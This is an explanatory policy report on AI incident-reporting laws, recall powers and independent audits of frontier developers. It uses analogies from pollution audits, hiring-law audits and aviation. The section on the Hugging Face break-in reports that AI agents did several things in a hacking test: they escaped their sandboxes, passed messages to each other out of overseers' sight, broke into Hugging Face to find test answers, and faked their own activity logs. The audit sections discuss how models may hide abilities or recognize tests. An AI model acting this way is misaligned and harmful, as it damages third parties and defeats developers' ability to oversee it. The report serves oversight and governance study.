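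| California SB 53 | weight theft or tampering, or loss of control, that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
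| New York RAISE Act, expected to apply from January 2027 | same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | similar to California, but weight theft and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | no figure in the summary | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

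The deadlines in the EU row come from the code, while the AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay". The first report under the code covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer plans to do. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

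In California, every developer above the compute threshold must report, but only those that also meet the revenue test can face the penalty.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it never meant to release. It ran many *agents*, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what followed:

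- **May 12:** an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software service
- **May 26:** an agent reaches the internet without permission
- **July 5:** after an outage, security staff open an incident; they repair the service, and testing resumes
- **July 8:** agents regain internet access and rebuild their message board
- **July 11:** agents break into Hugging Face
- **July 19:** an alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents' activity
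- **July 20:** OpenAI connects the activity to the attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. An unreleased model carried out most of the break-in, and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The break-in was harmful and also pointless, since many of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grading program would have accepted.

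Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and it informed the police, but it didn't yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the intrusion on July 21.

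OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some of the unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't realize what the agents had been doing. The company also had a monitor that reads models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

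OpenAI then locked away the unreleased model and paused part of its training work. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they must halt the activity.

### When a regulator would have known

OpenAI had signed the European code, which requires companies to report a serious cyberattack within five days. It learned of its models' involvement on July 20, so the deadline would have been July 25. Foo (2026) quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had found similar break-ins by its own models, told them about the incidents before the incidents became public. For OpenAI, that means no later than July 21. However, a briefing is not a written report, and the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2.

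It is uncertain whether the AI Act applied, because the model that led the attack was never on the market. The argument that it applied is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model would be an obvious test of whether the Act requires a report.

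An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law require injury, death or catastrophic damage. The fourth requires that the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

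KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, because the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the incident was reportable, though the increase in catastrophic risk is still debatable. The state gave its verdict 16 days before that evidence came out. Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition requires the developer to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

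If California's definition had covered the break-in, the report would have been due by August 4. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, but its law wasn't in force and uses the same definition as California's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control.

All these dates fall after the attack, because the time limit starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If developers had to report failed containment even when nobody outside the company was harmed, the time limit could have started in late May. With a 72-hour limit, a regulator might have known about the failure by about the end of May, six weeks before the break-in, but only if the team that noticed the problem had recognized its importance. The European code defines such *near misses* but calls for data on them only in the report on a serious incident.

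### What has become public

Very little information has become public through the official systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed one filing, about a dormant website that OpenAI's agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. A spokesperson wouldn't say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

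Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models.

California accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is due from January 2027. Until then, nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports, if any, the portal has received. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

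Most public knowledge therefore comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all described cases in which their agents entered other organizations' systems. Public databases also help. The OECD's entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated July 20, the day before OpenAI's disclosure. But a database built from public information can't include an incident that only the developer knows about.

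### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

The EU has had the broadest enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model, and seek access to it, including its source code. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request can be fined. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers there legally binding.

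The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with turnover of $20 billion. The unit responsible has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, which *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the first enforcement test of the rules. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

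California's SB 53 gives the state no power to recall a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for a penalty, and has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. It has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

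The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without a working shutdown mechanism could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

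A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the larger fine and still keep most of that revenue while it fought the order in court. The July FRONTIER Act has a lower daily maximum of $10 million per violation, but makes willful defiance a crime, which executives would probably take more seriously. Under that bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic could not demand such a hearing over the June export letter.

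None of these powers would have made much difference in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its alert went off, before any official knew there was a reason to order a shutdown. Shutdown powers are useful mainly against a company that refuses to stop or disagrees with the government about the danger.

### Why companies might not report

Suppose a developer expects that reporting an incident will cost it $50 million in lost business, and sees a 20 percent chance that the authorities will find out if it stays silent. The expected penalty for silence is only $200,000 under California's maximum, but $120 million under the EU's for the company with $20 billion in turnover. A small penalty can still encourage reporting if customers would punish a cover-up more than an honest report, but a company can't be sure they would.

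Reporting is less risky for companies when reports are confidential and aren't treated as confessions. The Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. American aviation regulators go further and usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI law could offer similar protection for near misses, while keeping heavy fines for companies that hide serious incidents.

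Companies can't report incidents they don't detect. A rule based only on reports would make a developer with poor monitoring look safer than one that searched its records carefully. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would reduce this advantage.

### When withdrawal comes too late or does harm

A developer can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs the model on its own computers. A recall order for an open-weight model can at most stop the developer and websites from distributing more copies.

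A sudden withdrawal also hurts users who depend on the model. A hospital might have built its patient records system around it, or a security team might be using it to repair a network. Hugging Face had a similar but smaller problem in July, when the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked the attack records it was trying to analyze. It instead used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. An order could reduce the damage by leaving an older version running or by letting vetted users keep access for a few weeks.

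Speed is a harder problem. If a product causes harm at a steady rate, the total is roughly

rate × (time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to withdraw).

Even a late withdrawal of Vioxx spared many people, because the drug was causing, by Graham's estimate, about 1,400 to 2,200 extra cases of serious heart disease a month in the United States. At Hugging Face, the agents had spread across several of the company's systems by the second day, and OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in. Cutting the reporting deadline from five days to two would not have prevented that spread.

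The formula doesn't apply to harm that happens once and can't be undone. If a model has already helped someone make a contagious virus, withdrawing the model won't stop the virus from spreading.

### The case for relying mainly on this stage

Real use reveals far more than testing does. If a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, 3,000 tests have only a 0.3 percent chance of showing it. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the failure happens about 100 times on the first day. Even if only one victim in a hundred complains, the developer hears about it within a day or so. Monitoring also covers updates and tools added after a pre-release review, and it doesn't delay the release of safe models. For harms such as bad medical advice, faulty code or a chatbot that encourages delusions, there is a strong case for releasing models and monitoring them closely, provided the developer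 has to act on what it finds.

The case for relying on incident reports and monitoring after release is weak for the dangers that approval laws are mainly about. Nobody would accept 100 serious attempts to make a pathogen in order to discover that a safeguard fails once in a million uses. Some of the people who get past a safeguard will also have no reason to report it, because they got what they wanted. Neither approval at release nor monitoring afterwards would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

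For models in training or internal use, it would be more useful to require developers to report failed containment early and to give a regulator the power to stop the work. Requiring approval before release could strengthen that duty to report, because a developer that needed approval for its next model would have a reason to report problems with the current one.

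## What an independent audit of an AI developer examines

A developer reports an incident only if it notices the problem and decides that it qualifies as an incident. An auditor can look for problems the developer overlooked or chose not to disclose. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet without permission. If an outside auditor had interviewed that team in June, the company's leaders might have understood the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face.

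The best-known kind of AI audit examines a model's behavior, using the same sorts of tests a developer runs before release. An audit of the developer's practices covers how the company protects its models' weights, how its staff use unreleased models, and whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework.

Auditors can also study the effects of an application once people depend on it. In a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients, an auditor could compare the program's rankings with what later happened to the patients. Suppose the program gave low priority to 2 percent of the seriously ill patients who spoke English and 6 percent of those who didn't. Tests of the underlying model would probably miss this difference, because the error might come from how nurses enter symptoms. The auditor would need the hospital's cooperation more than the developer's.

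Frontier AI laws mostly regulate the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole, because an accurate audit of one part can give a false impression of the rest. A company may control its public chatbot well while running a riskier model internally. It may loosen a safeguard after the audit, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks. It may also protect its public service well but its model weights poorly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards.

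### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor examines the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model that can take over a water plant's network. They first agree that the audit will cover every model the company's staff used between January and June. If it covered only models on sale, it would have excluded Heron until June 1.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own safety framework. In its framework, this company promises to run a hacking test before staff start using a new model. A company that promised less would find the same audit easier to pass.

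The auditor and the developer then agree on access. The developer will provide server logs, test reports and interviews, but the auditor has to read the most sensitive files at the company's offices.

The auditor then gathers evidence by listing the 12 models that staff used and comparing the date each was first used, according to the server logs, with the date of its hacking test. Staff began using Heron on March 8, but its test took place on March 19. In an interview, a manager explains that the mock water plant was out of order and that nobody had the authority to make staff wait. The logs are better evidence than the manager's memory because the servers recorded the dates before anyone was thinking about an audit.

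If there are only 12 models, the auditor can check them all. But a large company may have made hundreds of decisions about releases and safeguards, so the auditor has to take a sample. If the company broke its rules in 15 of 300 decisions, a random sample of 30 has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one violation. If it broke them only once, the chance is 10 percent, so a sample that size will probably miss a single violation, even a serious one.

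The auditor finds that the developer broke its promise for one of 12 models. The auditor also explains in the report how serious this was and what they couldn't check. The developer may correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say that if the developer had refused to provide the logs without a good reason, the auditor should have counted that against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence.

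The board gets the full report, and the public gets a version without trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The developer might then program its servers to block staff from any model without a test result, and the auditor would return to check that the block worked. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. They suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor safeguards that can change from day to day.

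### What each kind of access reveals

With *black-box* access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its answers, but can't see inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives the auditor evidence about the system itself, not just the company's description of it, and the same method works on any model. But the paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

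*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. It recommends *white-box* access, which lets the auditor work with the model's weights and internal activity. An auditor who can only send queries must guess which wording might get past a safeguard. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small change to a request would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer, make that change and repeat. This can find weaknesses that thousands of guesses would miss.

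White-box access also helps when a model might be hiding an ability. The auditor can fine-tune the model on a few hundred examples of hacking and test it again. If it now succeeds at tasks it used to fail, it probably had most of the skill already, because so little training could hardly have taught it from scratch. The auditor can also compare the model's internal activity during the audit with its activity in ordinary use, to look for signs that it recognizes the test.

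Many arrangements fall in between, and these are often called *gray-box* access. A developer might show the auditor the probability that the model gives each possible next word, or let the auditor turn off the model's safeguards, without handing over the weights.

Casper and colleagues call access to documents, code, training data and internal test results *outside-the-box* access. For an audit of a company's practices, this matters more than access to the model. Querying the model would not have shown that Heron's developer skipped a test for 11 days. Documents also make testing more efficient. If the company's staff found that a safeguard was weak in Portuguese, the auditor can start there. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written policy.

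Developers have good reason to worry about deep access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or lose a laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices, work at the company's offices and divide the work among different people. A more technical option is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer where the auditor can run tests without seeing the model's weights and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

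Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had. A team's report that it found no dangerous hacking ability is much stronger evidence if the team had the model's weights for three months than if it only sent queries for a week.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could therefore find that a company's safeguards were terrible. Brundage and colleagues emphasize that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

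| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | one system, through queries with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | key systems in more depth; logs, safety cases, incident records and computing records; staff from several teams | problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
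| AAL-3, high | several years; several million dollars a year | the weights of every model; any record, process or employee | deception that defeats the monitoring; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | tamper-evident logs, the chips themselves, and sites and staff at short notice | entirely new ways of cheating |

To move from AAL-1 to AAL-2, a developer has to give the auditor access to its internal records, and the auditor has to verify the developer's statements instead of taking them on trust. The auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to check the results. It also checks that customers are getting the model that was tested, for example by putting the same questions to both versions many times and comparing how often each answer appears.

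AAL-3 requires auditors to have unrestricted access for years and to be paid by someone other than the developer. It also requires a very precise account of how the company uses its computers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records account for 97 percent of their time over a year. The missing 3 percent comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to secretly train the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier. Most of the gap might be idle time or repairs, but the auditor would have to show that.

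At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Several independent teams inspect the sites without warning, and some of them try to defeat the monitoring system. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become practical during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Cost shouldn't keep the largest developers from reaching AAL-2, since $1 million is 0.01 percent of a $10 billion annual AI budget.

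Published outside reviews have been more modest. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review is a good way to find conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, but the reviewer can't tell whether the company has described its monitoring correctly without examining the monitoring itself.

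METR's later review of Mythos 5.1 was broader but quick. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, it was AAL-1 at most, because so much of the evidence came from the company. It was still useful because outsiders learned what METR had and hadn't been able to check. The companies in the White House accord have to hire external auditors by the end of December, but an audit at any of these levels would apparently satisfy that promise.

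### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system they call a *regulatory market*. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every company in the industry must then buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which one.

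The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods than a government agency could write into a rule. They might also compete to be lenient. In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government prevents this by measuring results and revoking the licenses of regulators whose clients do badly.

California adopted part of this idea on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how independent verification organizations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state's Government Operations Agency will choose which organizations qualify as verifiers under SB 813 and has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria.

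The laws do more to create a supply of auditors than to create demand for them. SB 53, the state's main law on frontier models, doesn't require an outside audit, so the first customers may be companies that want to reassure clients or insurers. These companies would presumably choose and pay the verifier. The registry could still matter later. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) described an early version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute, so a future law could require audits without defining an auditor.

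The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a bill that differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

### Verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether the framework and the company's handling of risk are good enough.

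| | Annual audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | large and very large developers | very large developers |
| Who licenses the examiner | nobody, but the examiner must be competent | the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses and pays | the developer, which can't make payment depend on the result | the developer chooses and presumably pays |
| Access | records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the audit | the same, including for continuous monitoring |
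| Reports | every year | at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| Publication | summary and redacted report within 30 days | summary and redacted report within 30 days |

To get a license, a verification organization must submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the organization is independent of the AI industry. The organization can lose its license if its methods become obsolete or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, but it can keep the license if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

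If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings and the verifier's opinion. Meanwhile, the model can stay on sale. The verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. It must do so within 72 hours, for a possible emergency order.

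The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond to the verifier, but none for responding with a refusal. The system's strength therefore depends heavily on rules that the Under Secretary would still have to write about when corrections are compulsory. By contrast, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law and can face the daily penalty. A company could therefore be worse off with a strict framework that it sometimes breaks than with a weak one that it always follows. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks would limit this problem if they were demanding enough.

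The standard for verification is also loose. A developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of the catastrophe. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Read as simple arithmetic, the standard would allow any probability of catastrophe below 5 percent. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill leaves this weighing, and the initial decision to release, to companies with a strong incentive to go ahead.

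Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new and risky business, but it also reduces the threat of lawsuits that might otherwise make a careless verifier more thorough.

If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until six months after that, in early 2029.

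Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill keeps the verification organizations and still sets no binding federal safety standards. The full text was not yet available when Trahan released the summary, according to Targeted News Service, so the July version's deadlines, access rules and immunity for verifiers could all change.

### Private verifiers or government testers

The nonprofit Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the July bill for licensing competing organizations instead of writing one testing method into law. New ways to test models appear every few months, and a private firm can adopt one much faster than an agency can amend a regulation.

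Fathom also relies on the government's power to revoke a verifier's license when its work proves inadequate. Revocation works best for common failures. Suppose a careless verifier has five clients, each with a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe a year is about 5 percent, so if the government waited for one before acting, the verifier would keep its license for about 20 years on average. For rare disasters, the government has to judge the verifier's methods or have someone else repeat its work. The July bill allows the Under Secretary to order such repeat assessments at any time.

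Competition among auditors may also be weak. If five very large developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $15 million, enough to support a few small firms. A firm with two clients would lose half its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason to keep both happy. Brundage and colleagues recommend a national body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also recommend alternatives to having developers pay for audits.

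Government testers, such as the evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies, don't depend on developers for income. They can use classified intelligence about foreign hackers, and they can run the same secret tests on every company's models to compare them.

Government testers answer to politicians. Since CAISI no longer publishes its safety reports, a company with political connections in the White House might hope that a bad result would stay private. Under the July bill, a private verifier's findings would become public within 30 days, with redactions. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits, which could mean audits by government testers or private verifiers.

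Government staff and private auditors could each do the work they do best. Government staff could run the tests that involve weapons or secret intelligence, while private auditors check security, internal use and adherence to safety frameworks. The regulator could assign the private auditors and pay them from a fee on developers. This would remove much of the competition Hadfield and Clark hoped for, though a market with only five customers might not have much competition anyway.

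## Whether outside audits find problems

Audits of frontier developers are too new to judge by their results. Regulators in other fields have relied on outside auditors for much longer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested whether auditors are more honest when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many high-polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and report to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can ban auditors who file false readings. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile mill cost around 40,000, so many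 auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. They left 240 plants to hire their own auditors and randomly selected the other 233 for a package of changes:

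- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more, and the least accurate earned less

Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat measurements at a sample of plants in both groups. The first two rows of the table cover particles in smoke, where "just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

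| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of particle readings were above the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked in both groups reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

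About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The decline was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The 0.21 figure is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

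Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the board enforced its limits. When its inspectors found pollution at more than 10 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time, so a plant just over the limit had little reason to expect either response to an honest report.

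The experiment can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but Duflo and colleagues hadn't randomized its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take higher pay and keep inventing readings if nobody rechecked them, and with rechecks alone, plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

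### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

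The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Employers also have a reason to keep bad results quiet. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' point that an audit showing bias could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might advise that publishing nothing is safer. The published audits may therefore make the tools look fairer than they are. After interviewing 16 experts and practitioners, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues concluded in *Auditing Work* that the law had not effectively established an auditing system, partly because it leaves important terms unclear.

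The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

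A regulator with only about five very large AI developers to watch would notice a missing audit immediately, but it would be less likely to notice that a developer had left an internal model out of the audit's scope.

### Large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the proposals for AI. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as risks to public health or elections. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.

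Auditors do report faults under this system. According to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, 18 of the first 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion, meaning the auditor found at least some failures. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports and found negative opinions on systemic-risk duties for only one company, X. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork was in order. Three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a fresh risk assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one.

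The law gave the auditors few standards for judging compliance. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some benchmarks came from the platforms being audited. Zornetta (2026) found significant difficulties in how auditors checked the platforms' claims, even for the simpler duty to publish information.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X also said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but it never produced the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

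BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. X may have had other reasons for switching auditors, and some EU laws require companies to change auditors periodically. Still, other auditors can see that after FTI wrote the harshest report, X replaced the firm.

Being paid by the client doesn't always have this effect. FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Despite the independent auditor and public report, Pornhub again refused to verify all users' ages, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites.

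OpenAI will soon have to hire such an auditor too, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the law's audits will cover ChatGPT's search function, which is only part of what people use it for.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

To certify aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on some Boeing employees to examine the company's designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays them, and they work alongside the people whose designs they check.

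In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later after a similar fault. The two crashes killed 346 people.

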